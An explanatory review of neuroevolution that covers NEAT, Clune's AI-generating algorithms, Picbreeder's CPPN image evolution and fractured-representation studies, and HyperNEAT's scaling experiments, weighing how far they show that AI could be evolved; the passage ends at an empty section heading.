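# Large-scale neuroevolution and indirect encodings as evidence that AI could be evolved

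## Evolving neural networks and the idea of an evolved AI

Neuroevolution produces artificial neural networks by repeated variation and selection. A program makes a set of slightly different networks, measures how well each performs a task, discards the poor performers and makes altered copies of the rest. Researchers were already using this method in the early 1990s, mostly to make controllers for robots and other simulated agents. Nearly all of today's best-known AI systems get their abilities from a different method, backpropagation.

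Neuroevolution nonetheless figures in arguments about the future of AI because biological evolution produced the human brain, and a computer version of the process might produce something comparable. The experiments differ widely in how much they support that idea, depending on what the program varies, how it scores the results and how much it leaves to other methods.

### Weights, backpropagation and reinforcement learning

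A neural network is a function built from many simple units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by numbers called weights, adds up the products together with a constant called a bias, and passes the sum through a fixed curve. Units stand in layers, and each layer feeds the next. With two hidden layers between input $x$ and output $y$, the whole calculation is

$$h_1 = f(W_1x + b_1), \quad h_2 = f(W_2h_1 + b_2), \quad y = f_{out}(W_{out}h_2 + b_{out}).$$

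A neural network computes an output $y = F(x, W)$ from an input $x$, where $W$ is the list of all its weights and biases. Training means finding a good $W$. *The Fundamentals of Neuroevolution*, a chapter from the 2025 textbook by Sebastian Risi, Yujin Tang, David Ha and Risto Miikkulainen, gives the example of a simulated two-legged walker whose controller takes in 24 sensor readings and outputs four motor torques. With two hidden layers of 40 units each, the controller would have 2,804 weights and biases, while large language models have billions.

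*Learning representations by back-propagating errors* (Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams, 1986) made backpropagation widely known. The algorithm runs an input through the network and measures the error between the actual output and the desired one. It then works backwards from the output layer, using the chain rule to find how fast the error would change with each weight. Gradient descent shifts every weight a little in the direction that lowers the error, and the process repeats. One backward pass yields a separate correction for every weight, however many there are. However, the method requires an error function that someone can write down and that varies smoothly with the weights.

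Where those conditions hold, backpropagation is hard to beat. The textbook chapter compares methods for training a small image-recognition network on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. Backpropagation reached 98.9% accuracy on unseen digits. The best evolutionary method, CMA-ES, which adapts the shape of its random variations as it goes, reached 98.1%, and a simple genetic algorithm reached 82.4%. These are single runs, so the gap of less than a point between backpropagation and CMA-ES means little, but chance is unlikely to explain why the genetic algorithm scored more than sixteen points below backpropagation.

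In reinforcement learning, an agent receives an observation, chooses an action, receives a numerical reward and repeats this until the episode ends. It tries to collect as much total reward as possible, but nobody tells it the right action at any step. The walker earns points for distance covered and loses a few for effort. If it falls, the cause may be an earlier clumsy step, which the final score does not identify. Standard reinforcement learning methods still estimate a gradient from the statistics of many attempts. *The Basics*, an earlier chapter of the textbook, argues that when rewards are rare or noisy, this estimate can be close to meaningless, and that one might as well ignore gradients and use only the total score.

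### The evolutionary loop

An evolutionary algorithm starts with a population of genotypes, the descriptions that it will mutate, usually filled with random numbers. It builds a phenotype, the working network, from each genotype and tests the network on the task. The network's score is its fitness, which in reinforcement learning is usually the total reward of an episode. The algorithm then selects the survivors, for instance by keeping the best fifth of the population, and replaces the rest with altered copies of them. It makes these copies either by mutation, which adds small random changes, or by crossover, which mixes the genes of two parents. The loop repeats until some network is good enough or the computing budget runs out.

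The choice of fitness measure strongly affects how well evolution performs. In the walker's world the terrain is random, so a weak controller can survive selection by getting an easy course. The textbook addresses this by averaging each candidate's score over 16 courses. Without averaging, evolved walkers scored 220 to 230, below the roughly 240 to 250 scored by PPO, a common reinforcement learning method. With averaging, they passed 300, the score that counts as solving the task. Evolution therefore beat PPO in this example only with averaging, which made each evaluation take sixteen times as much computation.

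Evolution can also be combined with gradient-based learning. *Energy Costs and Neural Complexity Evolution in Changing Environments* (2025) describes a population of 150 agents, each of which inherits a network structure, starting weights and settings for its own learning. Each agent trains with PPO for 1,000 episodes before the program measures its fitness over 100 new episodes, so selection favours networks that learn well over those that only start well. The best 15 become parents, the top two survive unchanged, and offspring replace the other 148. Offspring inherit the weights their parents started with, not what their parents learned.

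Stanley and Miikkulainen (2002), in *Evolving Neural Networks through Augmenting Topologies*, distinguish two ways for a genotype to describe a network. Direct encodings specify every unit and connection separately, while indirect encodings specify rules for building them. A direct table of all possible connections among $n$ units has $n^2$ entries, which is 10,000 for a hundred units and a hundred million for ten thousand. Frédéric Gruau's cellular encoding, developed in the 1990s, is indirect. Its genotype is a short program of cell divisions that grows a network from a single cell, and one gene can act at many places as the network grows. This keeps the genotype small, but one mutation may change many connections at once, and the rules make some networks much easier to reach than others. Stanley and Miikkulainen worried that this would bias the search unpredictably, and used direct encoding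 for their own method.

### NEAT

That method, NEAT (NeuroEvolution of Augmenting Topologies), evolves a network's structure together with its weights, and researchers still use it, as in the 2025 study of energy use. NEAT begins with the smallest possible networks, in which the inputs connect directly to the outputs. Mutation can add a connection between two units, or add a unit by splitting an existing connection. The link into the new unit gets a weight of 1 and the link out of it gets the old connection's weight, so the network at first behaves almost as before.

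Crossover between networks of different shapes had long been difficult. Suppose one parent has hidden units in the order A, B, C and another has them in the order C, B, A. Both compute the same function, yet swapping parts can produce a child with C, B, C, which has lost A. NEAT avoids this by giving each new connection gene a serial number that descendants inherit unchanged. Genes with the same number come from the same ancestor, so the program can line them up. It takes matching genes from either parent at random and unmatched ones from the fitter parent.

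New structure has another problem: it usually lowers fitness until its weights have had time to adjust, and plain selection would remove it at once. NEAT therefore sorts the population into species by genetic distance,

$$\delta = \frac{c_1E}{N} + \frac{c_2D}{N} + c_3\overline{W},$$

where $E$ and $D$ count the unmatched genes (at the end and in the middle of the genome), $N$ is the number of genes in the larger genome, $\overline{W}$ is the average weight difference between matching genes, and the coefficients set the balance. Networks closer than a threshold belong to one species, and the program divides each network's fitness by the size of its species. No species can easily take over, and a newcomer competes mainly with its own kind.

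Stanley and Miikkulainen tested NEAT on a cart that must keep two poles upright without information about speeds. NEAT needed 33,184 evaluations on average, against 169,466 for ESP, the best method with a fixed structure. Most of that gap came from ESP getting stuck and starting over about four times per solution. Apart from restarts, the two methods progressed at similar rates. On an easier version that included speeds, the difference between them was not statistically significant. Species did matter on that version, where NEAT without them failed in a quarter of its runs and took seven times as many evaluations when it succeeded. These experiments were tiny in scale, though, and NEAT's solutions to the easier task had between zero and four hidden units.

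### Clune's AI-generating algorithms

*Neuroevolution Arena* (2026) observes that much of the neuroevolution literature scores agents against fairly explicit objectives, such as a fixed benchmark or a contest with clear rules. Jeff Clune, then at Uber AI Labs and the University of Wyoming, had the much larger goal of producing general AI, by which he roughly means AI at least as smart as humans. In *AI-GAs* (2019), he proposed doing this by building an AI-generating algorithm, or AI-GA, that would itself learn architectures, learning algorithms and training environments.

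Clune contrasts this with what he calls the manual path, in which researchers discover the components of intelligence one at a time and someone eventually combines them. He lists dozens of candidate components and suspects that many more are missing. He finds combining them just as daunting, because components interact, and one that works well in some combinations fails in others. The most ambitious attempts he knew of had combined roughly six to thirteen components.

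Clune's case for the alternative starts from the history of machine learning. In computer vision, researchers first tried to program recognition by hand, with poor results. They then designed detectors for edges and textures and let a learning algorithm combine them. From about 2012 they had enough data and computing power to learn the whole system, and performance improved. Clune saw the same shift in network design, where architectures found by automated search had set records on the image benchmarks CIFAR and ImageNet, and he expected learning algorithms to follow. Oh, Farquhar and colleagues (2025) lend this some support in *Discovering State-of-the-art Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, concluding that automated methods may come to lead the design of such algorithms. But Clune was generalizing from cases in which people still chose the problem and the search method, and in vision the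 hand-designed detectors were replaced by ones learned through backpropagation rather than evolution.

Clune's plan has three pillars. The best studied is the automatic search for architectures. Another is meta-learning, in which an outer search over many tasks shapes a network so that it learns new tasks quickly. The outer search might find starting weights from which gradient descent needs only a few steps to learn a new task. Or it might set the weights of a recurrent network, which feeds its activity back into itself. The network can then learn during its lifetime through changes in that activity while its weights stay fixed.

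The third pillar is generating training environments automatically, which Clune considers the hardest of the three. An agent that only plays Go against itself will get very good at Go but will never learn to write a poem. Selecting directly for general intelligence would not help either. Bacteria would all fail an IQ test, so selection would have no differences to act on. Many ambitious goals are also deceptive objectives, meaning that improving the score leads the search towards a dead end and away from the best solution. For example, microwave ovens came out of radar research, and rewarding engineers for heating food a little faster each year would probably not have produced them.

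Clune would prefer an algorithm that keeps generating new challenges along with agents that can meet them. His group's first attempt, POET, paired obstacle courses with walking robots. When a robot could handle its course, the program made a slightly altered copy of the course, kept it if it was neither too hard nor too easy for the current robots, and moved the best performer in. Robots brought in from another course sometimes outperformed those that were stuck. But POET could vary only the hills, gaps and stumps in one kind of world.

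Clune's other main argument is that this is the only approach "we are certain can work", because Darwinian evolution, a very simple algorithm, has already produced the human mind from simple replicators. This is a sound existence proof, but it shows only that variation and selection can lead to general intelligence under the Earth's conditions and over the Earth's history. Nobody knows which of those conditions were essential, and a simulation contains only the ones its author thought to include. Clune bets that researchers can identify the essential ones and save orders of magnitude in computation. He also thinks this approach is unusually dangerous, because whoever first combines the right ingredients may realize it only afterwards, and a world built on ruthless competition may produce deceitful or violent minds.

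Clune appeals to Darwin but denies that AI-GAs are an "evolutionary approach", because the outer search could use gradients or Bayesian optimization (a statistical way of choosing the next trial) instead of evolution. He also admits that many machine learning researchers had written off evolutionary methods and might dismiss his idea by association. So an AI-GA that succeeded using gradients would prove Clune right without showing that evolutionary search can build AI, and a failure of evolutionary search would not refute him.

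### Four questions for each experiment

A search that succeeds with a few hundred weights may not work in large networks. CMA-ES, which did well on handwritten digits, tracks how every pair of weights varies together, so the amount of data it stores grows with the square of the number of weights. *The Basics* recommends it for fewer than about a thousand weights and puts the practical limit near ten thousand.

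Encoding a large network in a short genotype reduces the number of parameters to search, but it doesn't necessarily make the search easier. On a pole-balancing task where the network isn't given speeds, Gruau's compact cellular encoding took 840,000 evaluations, about 25 times as many as NEAT, which uses a direct encoding.

A search can succeed only if its search space contains a solution. A network without hidden units cannot compute "exactly one of these two inputs is on", whatever its weights, so a search confined to such networks would never find one that does. Clune's pillars call for a search space expressive enough to include, in principle, any learning algorithm.

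A search space may contain good solutions that the search seldom reaches with a feasible amount of computation. Stanley and Miikkulainen tested a version of NEAT that could not grow its networks and gave each one ten hidden units from the start. Some runs solved the easier pole-balancing task, so solutions existed, but four runs in five had found none after 1,000 generations. Natural evolution is the only process known to have produced general intelligence, and Clune himself calls the computation it took "unfathomable".

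## Picbreeder: evolving images with compositional pattern-producing networks

A compositional pattern-producing network, or CPPN, is a small neural network that generates a pattern one point at a time. Kenneth Stanley, one of NEAT's two inventors, introduced CPPNs in 2007 as an indirect encoding. Their best-known use was Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures. Researchers have since used Picbreeder's networks to study whether evolution can reach a goal someone sets for it, and whether the path a search takes to a network affects how that network works inside.

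### How a CPPN draws an image

To draw an image, a program feeds the CPPN each pixel's coordinates $x$ and $y$, usually along with its distance from the centre, and colours the pixel according to the output. Most units in an ordinary neural network apply the same function, but each unit of a CPPN has its own function from a short list. Picbreeder's list contained sine, cosine, the bell-shaped Gaussian, the S-shaped sigmoid, and the identity, which passes its input on unchanged.

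Suppose that a network computes

$$v(x, y) = e^{-x^2}\sin(5y),$$

with $x$ and $y$ both running from −1 to 1. The Gaussian has the same value at $x$ and $-x$, so the left half of the image mirrors the right. The sine repeats every $2\pi/5 \approx 1.26$ units, which produces horizontal bands that fade to about 37% of their strength at the left and right edges. The formula contains no list of pixels. A program can evaluate it at 16,384 points for a 128 × 128 image or at a million points for a sharper one, and the genotype stays the same size.

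CPPNs normally add weighted signals, whereas this example multiplies them, but the symmetry holds either way. Any unit that depends on $x$ only through the Gaussian gives the same output on both sides. Adding a little of the raw $x$ to the sine's input would shift the bands slightly on one side, producing imperfect symmetry like that of real faces.

Stanley meant the CPPN as an abstraction of biological development. Cells in an embryo respond to chemical signals that depend on their position, and the body takes shape over many rounds of growth. The CPPN keeps the dependence on position but omits growth and the interactions between neighbouring cells. It takes a position as numerical input and directly computes the finished value, which can be a colour or, in the method called HyperNEAT, the weight of a connection in a larger network.

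The choice of functions favours symmetry and repetition, but it does not produce recognizable pictures by itself. In *Picbreeder*, the main paper about the website, Secretan, Beato and colleagues (2011) compared images made of random pixels with images from randomly evolved CPPNs. The random pixels looked like static. The CPPN images had visible structure but did not look like anything familiar, so finding a face or a car still required selection.

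### The Picbreeder website

Picbreeder opened in August 2007 and left the selection to its users. A visitor saw 15 images, picked the most appealing ones, and got 15 new images from networks that NEAT had bred from those that generated the chosen images. As NEAT enlarged the networks, the images could become more complex. Users could publish results they liked, and anyone else could then continue evolving them.

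This last feature, called branching, dealt with the main weakness of earlier systems, which was that a single user typically tired after 10 to 20 generations. By August 2010 users had published over 7,500 images, 88% of which continued from an image already on the site. The average image had about 151 generations behind it, spread over roughly ten earlier sessions. Stanley reports in *The Picbreeder Experiment* that after seven years Picbreeder had almost 10,000 images and over 1,000 users.

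The ten most productive users, about 2% of those registered in 2010, had published over half of the top-rated images. The networks were small, with about 50 units and 147 connections on average. Secretan and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.09 between an image's total generations and its average rating, so images that evolved for longer were not noticeably more popular.

### Evolving towards a chosen image

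Users who came to Picbreeder wanting a particular picture, such as a flower or a butterfly, rarely managed to breed it. Woolley and Stanley (2011), in *On the Deleterious Effects of A Priori Objectives on Evolution and Representation*, tested whether an automatic search could do it. They took six images that users had already bred and made each one the target of new evolutionary runs, which used Picbreeder's algorithm and encoding but replaced the human with a fitness function.

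The function compared the brightness of every pixel, and the differences between neighbouring pixels, with those of the target. For $n$ such features, with values $c_i$ in the candidate and $t_i$ in the target, the fitness was

$$f = 1 - \left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(1 - e^{-5|c_i - t_i|}\right)\right)^2.$$

A perfect copy scores 1, and Woolley and Stanley counted anything above 0.75 as a success. They used a population of 150 instead of Picbreeder's 15, and did 20 runs for each target, each lasting up to 30,000 generations.

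| Target | Generations on Picbreeder | Connections on Picbreeder | Successful runs out of 20 | Mean generations in successful runs | Mean connections in successful runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 1 | 5 | 14 | 3,774 | 23.4 |
| Crescent | 12 | 7 | 11 | 3,500 | 26.4 |
| Eye | 12 | 16 | 1 | 4,840 | 24 |
| Warp | 5 | 12 | 0 | – | – |
| Butterfly | 90 | 75 | 0 | – | – |
| Skull | 74 | 57 | 0 | – | – |

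The lineage that led to the skull passed through 74 generations of 15 images each, or 1,110 images, while each failed run went through 4.5 million.

Woolley and Stanley attribute the failures to deceptive objectives. The skull's ancestors looked like a crescent, a doughnut and a dish. Users kept them because they were appealing, but selecting for resemblance to a skull would have eliminated them. Woolley and Stanley argue that a more accurate measure of resemblance would not help, because it would penalize those ancestors even more. The fitness function did work on a shorter search. When Woolley and Stanley supplied the right structure for the simplest image, leaving evolution only five weights to adjust, 19 of 20 runs succeeded.

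Even the successful runs produced bloated networks, which for the two simplest images had several times as many connections as the originals. Woolley and Stanley attribute this to the score, which rewards any small change that makes one more patch of the image match. Each patch then needs its own piece of network, and the search never finds the single function that would produce the whole pattern. Results like these support methods such as novelty search, which rewards new behaviour instead of progress towards a goal.

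The experiment is not a fair comparison, however, because nobody on Picbreeder had been aiming for the skull. It was one of thousands of images, and it became a target only because someone had already found it. Woolley and Stanley call it virtually impossible for a person to breed the skull again from scratch. They showed that a search for resemblance could not find images that the same algorithm had found before, but not that a search without a goal would find them again. They argue that evolution should be judged by the variety of interesting things it produces. That standard is reasonable for pictures, but it is little help to anyone who wants to evolve one particular thing, such as general AI.

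### Training networks to draw the same images

Gradient descent, however, could reproduce the skull. In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) used it to train networks to reproduce three Picbreeder images: the skull, a butterfly and an apple. Their first attempts kept the sparse, irregular wiring of the evolved skull network, and all three got stuck. They then rewrote each evolved network in ordinary layers, without changing what it computed. When they gave a copy of each layered network random weights and trained it for 100,000 steps on every pixel of a 256 × 256 image, the results looked almost exactly like the originals.

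Whether a target is deceptive depends partly on the search method. Gradient descent used a correction for each weight, while the evolutionary runs had only one score per candidate. Its task was also easier because it started with a structure known to be sufficient, whereas NEAT had to find both a structure and the weights.

Kumar and colleagues were more interested in how the evolved and trained networks produced the same picture. A CPPN is unusually easy to inspect because each unit has a value at every pixel, and one can display those values as an image. In the evolved skull network, left-right symmetry appears in the early layers and persists through the later ones. Different units correspond to the outline of the skull, the eyes, the nose and the mouth. In the trained network, most units show irregular patchwork, and the two sides match only in the final output, after twelve layers.

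Kumar and colleagues call the trained network's organization a fractured entangled representation. It is fractured because the network represents a single regularity, such as the symmetry of a face, in several unconnected places. It is entangled because features that should vary independently affect each other. The opposite is a unified factored representation, in which each regularity is represented once and independent features stay separate. They hypothesize that conventional training towards a fixed objective tends to produce fractured entangled representations, possibly in large language models too, and that this harms a model's ability to generalize, create and keep learning.

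### Weight sweeps

The main evidence for this difference comes from weight sweeps. The experimenter varies one weight in small steps above and below its original value, holding the others fixed, and redraws the image at each step. In the evolved skull network, one weight opens and closes the mouth and another makes the skull wink. In the evolved apple network, a single weight swings the stem from side to side. Sweeps of the trained skull network instead distort the image and break its symmetry. In the trained apple network, a weight that changes the size of the apple also changes the stem.

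Mutations change a network's weights, so these sweeps give a fair idea of what its offspring would look like. Most offspring of the evolved skull would still be skulls, with different expressions, while most offspring of the trained skull would be damaged. The sweeps matter for gradient descent too, since further training also moves the network to nearby weights.

Kumar and colleagues chose which sweeps to print, although they released the full set. A more serious objection is that the trained network might have orderly features spread across combinations of units, where sweeps of single weights would miss them. They tested this by re-expressing each layer using the combinations of units along which its activity varied most, and found only slightly more order. When they swept groups of weights in random directions, the evolved skull still changed in sensible ways and the trained one still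 lost its coherence. Networks built only from ReLUs, the simple units common in deep learning, were also disordered.

Kumar and colleagues think the likely cause is the order in which features appeared. Symmetry entered the skull's lineage between generations 20 and 36, a face-like pattern followed, and the skull came last, so each stage could reuse what was already there. Gradient descent instead optimized directly for the finished image. They take the bloated networks that Woolley and Stanley got from NEAT as a sign that having a fixed target may matter more than the choice between evolution and gradient descent. They explicitly do not claim that Picbreeder's search is better than conventional training.

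### Follow-up tests

Lehman and Stanley (2026), in *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting*, tested whether a tidy network has a practical benefit. Catastrophic forgetting is the loss of old abilities when a network trains on something new. They took the same three Picbreeder networks and trained them by gradient descent on only part of an image, first towards a variant, such as the skull with its mouth open, and then back to the original. After each of 30 such cycles, they measured the damage to the rest of the image.

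The Picbreeder networks forgot less than the conventionally trained ones on all four variants, even though Lehman and Stanley had tried many sizes and settings for the conventional networks and used the best. Both kinds forgot badly when the variant was a large X painted across one side of the skull, a pattern that matches nothing in the evolved network's organization.

The four variants came from weight sweeps of the Picbreeder networks themselves, which gave those networks an advantage. Lehman and Stanley therefore had an image-editing model make two new targets, a skull with a smaller nose and one with a mouth that opens differently. The evolved network again forgot less, though not every edited target they tried worked equally well. Adding spare units to the evolved networks made them forget more, which suggests that their compactness partly explains why they forget less.

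In *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime* (2026), Do, Shah and colleagues, who had no part in the 2025 study, also found that the structure of the network matters. They kept the wiring of a Picbreeder network, gave it new random weights and retrained it by gradient descent. With the right settings, some of its units became symmetric. They then tried to get similar wiring without evolution by repeatedly removing units that nearly duplicated others in the same layer and retraining what was left. One network shrank from 5,477 weights to 343, and its remaining units looked much more orderly. The pruning worked best at a particular number of layers, which differed from image to image.

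To measure the effect, Do and colleagues changed each remaining weight slightly and asked an image-reading AI model whether the picture still showed, for example, a skull. Their score is the share of weights that pass this test. Three standard ways of removing weights scored zero on all three Picbreeder images, while their method scored above zero on each. But a weight with no effect on the picture would also pass, so a high score does not show that the weights control anything meaningful.

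In *Are UFOs Real?* (2026), Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues, including Lehman and Stanley, changed the training objective instead. They trained a second network to compress and reconstruct the first network's activity, and rewarded the first for being easy to compress as well as for correct answers. A network trained this way to draw the butterfly had visibly more regular units.

The same method helped a small transformer, the type of network behind language models, learn division in modular arithmetic. Such networks often memorize the training examples long before they can solve new ones. With the extra reward, the transformer reached 99% accuracy on new problems in about a twelfth of the usual training steps. Sheppard and colleagues conclude that open-ended search may not be necessary for good representations. If they are right, Picbreeder revealed a weakness in ordinary training that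 researchers may be able to fix without evolution.

### Human selectors and large models

Picbreeder also had human guidance that an automated search would lack. People like symmetry and recognize faces easily, and their choices shaped every lineage. *In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness* (Earle, Arulkumaran and colleagues, 2026) describes a rebuilt version of the site in which AI models that can interpret images replaced the human users. Each run had 2,000 sessions of 20 generations, mostly with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro making the choices.

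In the basic version, the models kept publishing near-copies of the same few forms. Their archive scored 0.614 for visual variety, compared with 0.681 for the human archive and 0.612 when a program made all the choices at random. Giving the model a thousand different personalities raised the score to 0.665, and the variety of subjects slightly passed the human level. But 10–20% of the images in the many-personality archives were uninterpretable noise. Earle and colleagues judge the human archive to be more diverse and evocative, and their results suggest that much of Picbreeder's success came from the people using it.

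The evidence about internal organization also rests on very few images. Kumar and colleagues analysed only three in detail, although they cite a 2018 study by Joost Huizinga and colleagues, which found that well-separated features are common across Picbreeder's networks. All these networks are tiny, and one of the functions they can use produces symmetry in a single step.

For large language models the evidence is indirect. Kumar and colleagues asked GPT-3, OpenAI's language model from 2020, to add up pencils, pens and erasers, and it was right all three times. It was wrong all three times when the items were chickens, ducks and geese in the same numbers, as if it had separate procedures for adding different things. GPT-4 gets both right. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that the later model may have a single procedure for addition, or its separate procedures may now cover more cases.

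Better answers from a language model cannot show whether its internal representation is fractured, because the hypothesis allows a fractured network to perform perfectly. The skull comparison worked because it used two networks that had the same outputs but different histories, and both were small enough to draw every unit as a picture. Kumar and colleagues had no such pair of language models, and a language model has far too many possible inputs to show its behaviour in a single image.

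## HyperNEAT: generating a network's connections from its geometry

HyperNEAT evolves a CPPN and uses it to compute the connection weights of a larger neural network. The CPPN takes the positions of two neurons, rather than the position of a pixel, and returns the weight of the connection between them. One small genotype can therefore specify the weights of a network of any size. Kenneth Stanley, David D'Ambrosio and Jason Gauci described the method in *A Hypercube-Based Encoding for Evolving Large-Scale Neural Networks* (2009). They wanted to narrow the gap between evolved networks, which were small, and biological brains, which can contain trillions of connections.

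### From coordinates to weights

The experimenter first gives every neuron in the larger network a fixed position. This layout is called the substrate. For a network that processes images, an obvious choice is a flat grid of input neurons, one per pixel, and a matching grid of output neurons.

For each pair of neurons that the design allows to connect, the program then feeds both sets of coordinates to the CPPN, which outputs a number. If the number is close to zero, the program leaves the connection out. Otherwise the number becomes the weight, usually after rescaling. The program runs the network on the task, and the network's score becomes the fitness of the CPPN. NEAT selects and mutates the CPPNs, so evolution never adjusts an individual weight of the larger network.

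On flat grids, each neuron has two coordinates, so every possible connection corresponds to a point $(x_1, y_1, x_2, y_2)$ in four-dimensional space. The CPPN in effect draws a pattern inside a four-dimensional cube, or hypercube, which gives the method its name.

A line of neurons is easier to follow. Suppose that there are inputs at −1, 0 and 1, outputs at the same three positions, and a CPPN that computes

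$$w(x_1, x_2) = e^{-(x_1 - x_2)^2}.$$

The weight is 1 between neurons at the same position, 0.37 between neighbours and 0.018 between opposite ends:

$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.37 & 0.018 \\ 0.37 & 1 & 0.37 \\ 0.018 & 0.37 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

A cut-off of 0.2 removes the two end-to-end connections and leaves seven local ones.

The same formula works for 101 inputs and 101 outputs spaced evenly along the line. It produces 10,201 weights, and the weight between −1 and 0 is still 0.37. The cut-off removes connections longer than about 1.27 units, which leaves 8,795. "Local" here means within a fixed distance, so the leftmost input, which connected to two outputs in the small network, connects to 64 in the large one. If the task needs shorter connections, a mutation to one weight of the CPPN can narrow the curve and change the large network's weights together.

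A direct encoding of the larger network would need 10,201 numbers. It could represent any pattern of weights, but it would contain no information about which neurons are close together. In checkers, for example, a piece's diagonal neighbours matter most. HyperNEAT can find a pattern of connections that suits one square and repeat it across the board. Convolutional networks, common in image recognition, also repeat a small set of weights across the image, but their designer imposes the repetition, whereas HyperNEAT has to discover which pattern to repeat.

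### The 2009 experiments

Stanley and his co-authors tested HyperNEAT on a visual task and on food gathering. In the visual task, two squares of different sizes appeared on a grid, and the most active output had to be at the centre of the larger square. The networks evolved on an 11 × 11 grid, which allows 14,641 connections between inputs and outputs.

The experimenters then used the evolved CPPNs to generate networks on larger grids, without further evolution. A 55 × 55 grid allows 9,150,625 connections, and Stanley and colleagues report successful networks with over eight million. In the food-gathering task, a simulated robot had to move towards food that it detected with a ring of sensors. A CPPN could also supply the weights for a robot with more sensors than the robots used during evolution.

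However, the visual task needs only a very simple pattern. Suppose the larger square covers nine cells and the smaller one covers a single cell. Suppose also that each output sums the input at its own position, with weight 1, and the four nearest inputs, each with weight 0.37. The output at the centre of the larger square then receives $1 + 4 \times 0.37 = 2.48$. The outputs along its edges receive at most 2.11, and the output at the small square receives 1. A two-dimensional version of the formula in the example above is therefore enough to solve the task on a grid of any size.

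Evolution had to find the one rule that the eight million weights follow. Stanley and colleagues write that the method shifts the difficulty of a problem away from its number of dimensions and towards its underlying structure. This is an advantage over searching for the weights one by one, but the number of connections is a poor measure of how hard the search was.

### Regular and irregular problems

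A pattern is regular if a short description can produce it, as with symmetry or repeated parts. HyperNEAT should do well when a good network has regular weights and badly when it does not. *On the Performance of Indirect Encoding Across the Continuum of Regularity* (Clune, Stanley and colleagues, 2011) tested this on three problems with adjustable regularity. It mainly compared HyperNEAT with a version of NEAT that had one gene for each weight and a fixed network shape, so both methods built networks with the same number of neurons.

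In the simplest problem, evolution had to reproduce a list of 81 target weights. Anywhere from none to all of them had the same value, and the rest were random. The direct encoding did equally well at every level of regularity. HyperNEAT improved with regularity only once more than about 30% of the weights were the same. After 1,000 generations, it beat the direct encoding only when all the weights were the same, tied with it when 90% were, and did worse when fewer were.

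In the 90% case, HyperNEAT gave every weight the common value within a few generations, but hundreds of generations later it still had not corrected the roughly eight exceptions. A change to the CPPN usually alters many weights at once, so it is difficult to correct one without changing its neighbours.

Matching a list suits direct encoding because each weight can improve independently. In the next problem, the network had to copy each of 49 inputs to its own assigned output, which requires 49 positive weights and 2,352 zeros. These weights interact, since a correct connection may bring no benefit while wrong ones still interfere with the same output. HyperNEAT outperformed direct encoding on every version with 49 inputs, even when the outputs were assigned at random, probably because setting nearly all the weights to zero is itself a regular pattern. Its lead shrank on smaller grids, and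 direct encoding did better on the smallest ones.

The most realistic problem was controlling a simulated four-legged robot with 12 joints. The controller had 800 connections and received the joint angles, signals from touch sensors in the feet, the tilt of the body and a sine wave that supplied a rhythm. Fitness depended on how far the robot travelled in six seconds. To make the problem less regular, Clune and colleagues gave some of the joints a constant error of up to 2.5 degrees. They ran each method 50 times at each of five levels of irregularity, from no faulty joints to all 12.

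HyperNEAT beat both the fixed-shape direct encoding and full NEAT when the robots had no faulty joints or only one. All 50 of its best robots without faults moved in a coordinated way. Usually all four legs bounded together, or three moved together while the fourth moved in the opposite direction, rather like a gallop. A few directly encoded robots also ran well, but most tripped or pushed their legs against each other. When Clune and colleagues removed the six-second limit, only HyperNEAT's robots kept going past six seconds on average.

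HyperNEAT lost this advantage when more joints were faulty. The fixed-shape direct encoding did significantly better than HyperNEAT when eight joints were faulty, and full NEAT did so when all 12 were faulty. An error of 2.5 degrees is small, so modest irregularity was enough to reverse the result.

HyperNEAT also benefited from how people had laid out the problem. The experimenters gave each leg its own row in the grid of neurons. When they reordered the rows, the few gaits that moved the legs in pairs used pairs from adjacent rows. In an earlier experiment, Clune and others had placed the neurons at random, and HyperNEAT performed worse. The layout gave the search information about which parts of the robot belonged together, so a poor layout could misdirect it.

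Clune and colleagues also looked at over a million mutations for each method. Among HyperNEAT's mutants, 5.8% were more than 20 times as fit as their parents, compared with 0.35% for the fixed-shape direct encoding and 0.21% for NEAT. Fitness was $2^{d^2}$, where $d$ is distance, so these robots did not travel 20 times as far. HyperNEAT also had more disastrous mutations, but selection discards those, so a wide spread of results can help evolution.

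### Adding direct encoding

To deal with the exceptions, Clune and colleagues combined the two encodings in a method called HybrID. HyperNEAT first runs for a set number of generations and finds an overall pattern. The program then turns each weight of the resulting networks into a separate gene, and evolution continues with the direct encoding.

On the robot problem, HybrID outperformed HyperNEAT by 5% with no faulty joints, 10% with one, 27% with four, 64% with eight and 44% with 12. The gains were statistically significant with four or more faulty joints. HybrID also beat both direct encodings at every number of faulty joints, so the pattern it got from HyperNEAT was useful even on irregular problems. The direct stage mostly left that pattern in place. In one run, the only visible change was a single strong connection.

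However, HybrID's second stage searches all 800 weights separately, so it would have the usual difficulties of direct encoding in a much larger network. Clune and colleagues suggest that learning during a network's lifetime could fine-tune the individual weights instead, which would leave evolution to supply a good starting pattern. This is closer to biology, but success would be evidence for evolution combined with learning, not for evolution alone.

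### Atari games from objects and from pixels

A video game screen contains far more information than the few carefully chosen signals the robot's controller received, and most of that information is irrelevant. Researchers at the University of Texas at Austin applied HyperNEAT to two Atari games, Asterix and Freeway, and beat earlier benchmarks on both. In 2014 they extended the work to 61 games and compared HyperNEAT with NEAT, CMA-ES and a simple method that evolved the weights of a fixed network.

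The networks received one of three kinds of input. The first was the positions of objects on the screen, identified using images that people had picked out for each game. The second was the raw pixels, and the third was repeatable random noise in place of the screen. The noise was a check on memorization, because an agent that scores well on it cannot be reacting to the game and must have found a sequence of moves that happens to work.

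Direct encodings did best with the compact object descriptions, while HyperNEAT could scale up to raw screen inputs. The evolved players beat human high scores on three games. A smaller comparison on Tetris gave a similar result. With raw screen inputs, NEAT's score never reached 10, while HyperNEAT's median passed 150. With hand-designed features, both did better, and NEAT eventually produced the best players.

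These results fit the regularity experiments. Neighbouring pixels have related meanings, and a CPPN can use that to treat large areas of the screen consistently. Once people have reduced the screen to a few meaningful numbers, a CPPN has less geometry to exploit, and being able to set each weight separately becomes more useful. HyperNEAT's advantage on pixels is therefore considerable, but the comparison also shows that much of the difficulty of playing these games lay in picking out the objects.

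### Van den Berg and Whiteson's critique

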